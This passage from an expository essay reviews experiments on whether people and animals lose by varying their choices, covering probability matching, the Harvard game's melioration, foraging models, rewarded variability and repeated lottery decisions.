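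The guarantee requires that differences between possible worlds soon show up in what the agent observes. It also requires the opponent to have a limited or quickly fading memory of old policies, and to respond only slightly differently to slightly different policies. People often don't meet these requirements for opponents. A neighbour who tolerates noise until ten o'clock but calls the police at one minute past is responding very differently to a small change, and one who never forgives a single late party has a memory that doesn't fade quickly enough.

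## Do people and animals lose by varying their choices?

Experimenters can offer someone the same choice hundreds of times with fixed odds and measure how much the person loses by varying. In the simplest experiments, there is no opponent to outwit and nothing useful left to learn, so the best policy is to do the same thing every time, but many people vary their choices anyway.

### Probability matching

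Suppose that either a green or a red light comes on in every round, and you earn a small sum for guessing which. The light is green 70 per cent of the time, at random. If you always guess green, you are right in 70 per cent of rounds. Many people instead guess green about 70 per cent of the time and red about 30 per cent, a habit psychologists call *probability matching*. They are right in only

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

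of the rounds. As Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, point out, every red guess swaps a 70 per cent chance of the money for a 30 per cent chance of the same money.

One reply is that people don't believe the lights are random, so they look for a pattern and guess red when they think it is due. If there were a pattern, someone who found it could be right every time. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, report two experiments that partly support this. Some of the people who matched were searching for patterns, and they were more likely to find one when it existed. Others were using win-stay, lose-shift, and in one experiment these were people with low working memory capacity. With two lights, that strategy means guessing whichever colour came up last, so people who use it guess green 70 per cent of the time without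 thinking about frequencies.

The search for patterns justifies less variation than it seems to. In a bandit problem, an agent has to try an option to learn about it, but here you see which light comes on whatever you guess. You could guess green every time while watching for a pattern, and guess red only when you had good evidence that red was more likely in a particular round. People who match may find patterns more often because they are still paying attention, but guessing red gives them no extra information.

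A search for patterns also can't explain all matching. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, found that people playing for money still matched when they had no way to identify or exploit a pattern. In a later experiment, the same researchers showed participants ten pairs of cups, each with one green cup and one red. They had hidden a dollar under one cup in each pair, chosen by rolling a die with seven green faces and three red ones. Participants knew this and made all ten guesses before seeing any result. The two most common responses were to guess green every time, which earns $7 on average, and to guess seven greens and three reds, which earns $5.80.

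The experimenters then described both strategies and asked which would earn more. Over 40 per cent of those who had matched chose the other strategy. When the experimenters asked other participants the same question before the game, more of them guessed green throughout. This suggests that many people match because they haven't thought of the alternative, and would themselves call it a mistake.

Koehler and James think the mistake comes from the useful habit of forecasting a whole series. People who are told about the die sensibly expect seven greens and three reds in ten rolls, but they then guess green about seven times and red about three. To test this explanation, *Banking on a Bad Bet* compared guesses over ten rounds of one game with guesses over ten different games, such as drawing a ball or spinning a wheel, all with the same 70 per cent odds. People matched less when the games differed,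 presumably because they were less inclined to think of the games as one series.

Some people don't choose the better strategy even when it is described to them. *Is probability matching smart?* (2003) reports three experiments with 1,557 university students. In one task, students chose among five described strategies, and about 35 per cent picked matching, roughly as many as picked the most profitable one. Those who picked the most profitable strategy scored higher on tests of cognitive ability. So when the odds are fixed and known, varying costs money, and people's reasons for it are mostly poor.

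### When the better option looks worse

People also lose money by varying their choices in the *Harvard game*, but the loss is much harder for them to notice. A player repeatedly presses one of two buttons, and the chance of a reward depends on how often they pressed the first button in the last ten rounds.

| Presses of the first button in the last ten rounds | Chance that the first button pays | Chance that the second button pays |
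|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 67% | 100% |

The second button is always more likely to give a reward in the current round, but each press of it lowers the chance of a reward from both buttons for the next ten rounds. If a player presses the first button in a share *m* of rounds, spread evenly, the average chance of a reward is (1 + *m*)/3. The best policy is therefore to press the first button every time, except in the last few rounds. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein and others found that people and pigeons tend to favour the second button. They named this tendency *melioration*, and many researchers took it as evidence that people are impulsive or irrational.

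In *Melioration as Rational Choice* (2013), Sims, Neth and colleagues had 12 students choose between two buttons for 800 rounds, and paid them 2 cents for each reward. Always pressing the first button would have earned $10.67 on average, and always pressing the second $5.33. The students pressed the first button 46 per cent of the time and earned $7.72 on average. Seven of them clearly favoured the second button and three the first. As a group, they didn't improve significantly over the 800 rounds.

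The students had to learn how the game worked by playing it. Sims and colleagues therefore built a model of an ideal learner, with perfect memory and no impatience, that had to solve the same problem:

1. It has to discover that earlier presses matter, and how many of them do. At first it thinks any number from none to ten equally likely.
2. It has to work out which histories are equivalent. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten presses, but only the number of first-button presses matters, so they amount to 11 states.
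3. It has to estimate the odds for each button in each state.

For roughly the first 200 rounds, the simplest hypothesis, that earlier presses don't matter, remains the most probable, and it makes the second button look better. From what the students had seen after 400 rounds, the ideal learner would have concluded in about half the cases that always pressing the second button was best in the long run. The ideal learner also favoured the second button when it played the game itself. If it pressed both buttons equally often at random, it would need more than 20,000 rounds, or nearly 24 hours of play, to learn that the first was better.

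Pressing the first button more often doesn't solve the problem. A player who presses it at random three times in four is rewarded on half of those presses, but on about 83 per cent of presses of the second button. Repeating the last choice with a probability of 75 per cent works much better, because it produces long runs of the same button. A player who did this could learn the truth in about as many rounds as the students had. For the same reason, repeating each action for a block of rounds helps against an opponent who reacts.

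The students each earned nearly $3 less than they would have with the best policy, but Sims and colleagues make a good case that the loss doesn't prove impatience. It is less clear that the students were choosing rationally. The model uses a rule of thumb to explore, and Sims and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't determine the best way to explore. The students also had a clue that the model doesn't appear to use. The instructions said they could win up to about $11, so a student heading for less than $8 could infer that a better policy existed.

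One result suggests that the students responded sensibly to their evidence. Those whose results would have given an ideal learner more reason to prefer the first button also pressed it more over the next 100 rounds, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.9 for most of the experiment. But habit could produce some of this correlation. A student who happened to press the first button in long runs would see better evidence for it, and might keep pressing it out of habit rather than because of that evidence.

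In earlier experiments, hints about how the game worked helped players, but some still chose the second button. Sims and colleagues found that even an ideal learner who knew that the number of first-button presses mattered would need several thousand rounds to learn the odds accurately. So continued melioration may not be good evidence of impatience unless the player has had a fairly complete explanation of the game.

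### Foraging for food

Animals face a similar problem when they don't know which feeding place is better. In 1978, the zoologist John Krebs and colleagues studied great tits facing a bandit problem, in which two feeding places offered different odds of food.

In the wild, the odds also change. Groß, Houston and colleagues, in *Simple learning rules to cope with changing environments* (2008), simulated foragers that follow one of two rules biologists have often applied to bees, fish, pigeons and other animals. Each forager estimates how good each place is and updates the estimate after every visit. Depending on its rule, it either visits places in proportion to their estimates, which resembles probability matching, or visits the place with the highest estimate. In their main example, a forager that always knew the current odds would find food on about 64 per cent of visits, and one that knew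 nothing would find it on 50 per cent.

Both rules gained a good part of this difference over a few hundred visits, but over very long periods they did hardly better than knowing nothing. After enough bad luck at one place, the forager's estimate for that place falls so low that the forager stops going back and never notices when the place improves. Groß and colleagues solved this by letting the estimate for a place rise slowly while the forager stays away. With this change, the rules continued to work over a billion simulated visits. The simulations show that returning to a place with a poor record can benefit a forager, but not that any bird returns for this reason.

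Switching too readily also hurts performance. In *Identification of conserved frontal neurophysiological markers of cognitive flexibility* (2025), 54 people and 11 rats made 300 choices between an option that rewarded them 80 per cent of the time and one that rewarded them 20 per cent of the time. The options swapped odds whenever the subject had chosen the better one eight times in a row. People reached 4.4 swaps per 100 choices and rats reached 2.6. In both species, subjects that more often stayed with the better option after a reward reached more swaps.

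A subject who left the better option after every failure would have had only a 21 per cent chance (0.8<sup>7</sup>) of following a first correct choice with seven more in a row. The number of swaps therefore partly measures persistence. But persisting with the better option also brought more rewards, since it was four times as likely to be rewarded as the other.

How much an animal loses by trying something else depends on how well it is already doing. If an untried place has an even chance of providing food, a rat that now finds food on 90 per cent of visits loses 0.4 of a meal on average by trying it once, while a rat that finds food on 20 per cent of visits gains 0.3. Stahlman and Blaisdell, in *Reward Probability and the Variability of Foraging Behavior in Rats*, describe a well-established tendency for behaviour to vary more when rewards are less likely. Researchers have suggested that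 this tendency is adaptive. The calculation shows why it might be, but frustration could produce the same behaviour in an animal with no interest in information.

Some variation may have no purpose. In *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026) attribute variation in people's and rats' foraging to randomness in the choice itself.

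Researchers at the University of Iowa had pigeons peck five-button sequences about 30,000 times over eight months. The birds varied less as time went on, but their favourite sequences kept changing. The psychologist Edward Wasserman, who worked on the study, considers this inconsistent with the *law of effect*, the principle that rewards strengthen the behaviour they follow. *Pigeons Never Settle On a Winning Strategy, Even When It Pays Off* reports that every sequence earned food. If so, the birds lost nothing by changing favourites, but they also had nothing to gain unless the rules changed, so the experiment can't show whether the habit is useful elsewhere.

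### When variety earns the reward

Some experimenters reward subjects specifically for varying their choices. In *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task*, Belkaid, Bousseyrol and colleagues (2020) rewarded mice for non-repetitive sequences of choices. The mice gradually varied more and ended up choosing almost at random, which earned a reward most of the time. They did better than if they had repeated one choice, but worse than if they had learned a suitable sequence and followed it. Choosing at random may still suit an animal that can't remember a long sequence, because it requires no memory of earlier choices.

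Reynders, Verguts and Braem (2026) ask how humans, pigeons and rats manage to vary in such tasks. Their paper, *Adaptive variability in humans, pigeons, and rats*, first appeared as *Strategic variability in humans, pigeons, and rats*. It uses a learning model in an environment that pays only for highly variable behaviour, and tests three ways to produce it:

- adding randomness to each choice;
- learning faster, so that an option quickly gains value when it pays and quickly loses it when it stops paying;
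- remembering how often one has chosen each option, and raising the value of the neglected ones.

In simulations, each method helped the agent earn more. Reynders and colleagues then fitted the model to existing data from the three species. All three species could vary their choices a great deal, but only humans raised the value of options they hadn't chosen. Raising these values helps the agent avoid repeating itself. Groß and colleagues made a similar change to their foraging rules, but there it helped the forager notice improvements.

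Someone who always returned to the most neglected option would go through the options in a fixed order, so without some added randomness, the human method would be as predictable as alternating in matching pennies.

The simulations show that varying is advantageous in this environment, and the fitted model describes how choices depend on earlier ones. Neither shows that a subject is trying to be unpredictable. In *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, Nergaard and Holth (2020) accept that subjects vary more when rewards depend on it, but question whether the rewards strengthen variability itself. When an action is no longer rewarded, an animal may switch to another until that one is no longer rewarded either. It would then look as if it had learned to vary, although it had only responded to each success or failure.

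### The same gambles five times

Subjects in most of these experiments could learn from results, but Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, gave theirs no results until the end. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each. After the 75 decisions, they drew one at random and played out the chosen lottery for real money. People could also postpone a decision, but they paid 50 pence or cents if that decision was drawn.

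People's choices became more coherent although they had learned nothing about the lotteries. The first time through the menus, 34 per cent of people made choices that fitted a single strict ranking of the lotteries. By the fifth time, 57.5 per cent did. The share whose choices were intransitive fell from 25 to 12 per cent, and the average decision time fell from about 21 seconds to 8.

These figures concern coherence within each round, which doesn't require choosing the same lottery in every round. Over all five rounds, 34 people made choices that fitted one strict ranking. Another 46 sometimes chose differently from the same menu, but a single ranking with ties could explain their choices. They may have found some lotteries equally good, and so had no reason to choose the same one each time. But most of them also fit a model in which a person's ranking changes at random from one decision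 to the next, so we can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

The changes usually cost people little. On seven of the nine menus with two lotteries, both had the same average prize and differed only in risk, so switching between them made no difference to expected winnings. On the other two, one lottery was plainly better, by about 1 pound or euro on average. In the first round, 21 people failed to choose the better lottery on at least one of these two menus, compared with nine in the last round, so some people's first choice was a mistake that they later corrected.

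Dohmen and Gerasimou also asked people who had switched between the first and last rounds which of the two lotteries they now preferred. About 71 per cent named the one they had chosen last, and about 26 per cent the one they had chosen first. This fits the idea that people were working out what they liked as they chose. They may also have remembered their latest choice better and wanted to stand by it.

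Repetition didn't make people more willing to choose. In every round, 15 or 16 per cent of them postponed at least one decision. Two-fifths of all postponements concerned one menu, which had two lotteries with awkward odds and the same low average prize. Twenty people postponed that decision all five times, perhaps because they found the lotteries incomparable, as the graduate found teaching and nursing, or thought the choice wasn't worth the effort.
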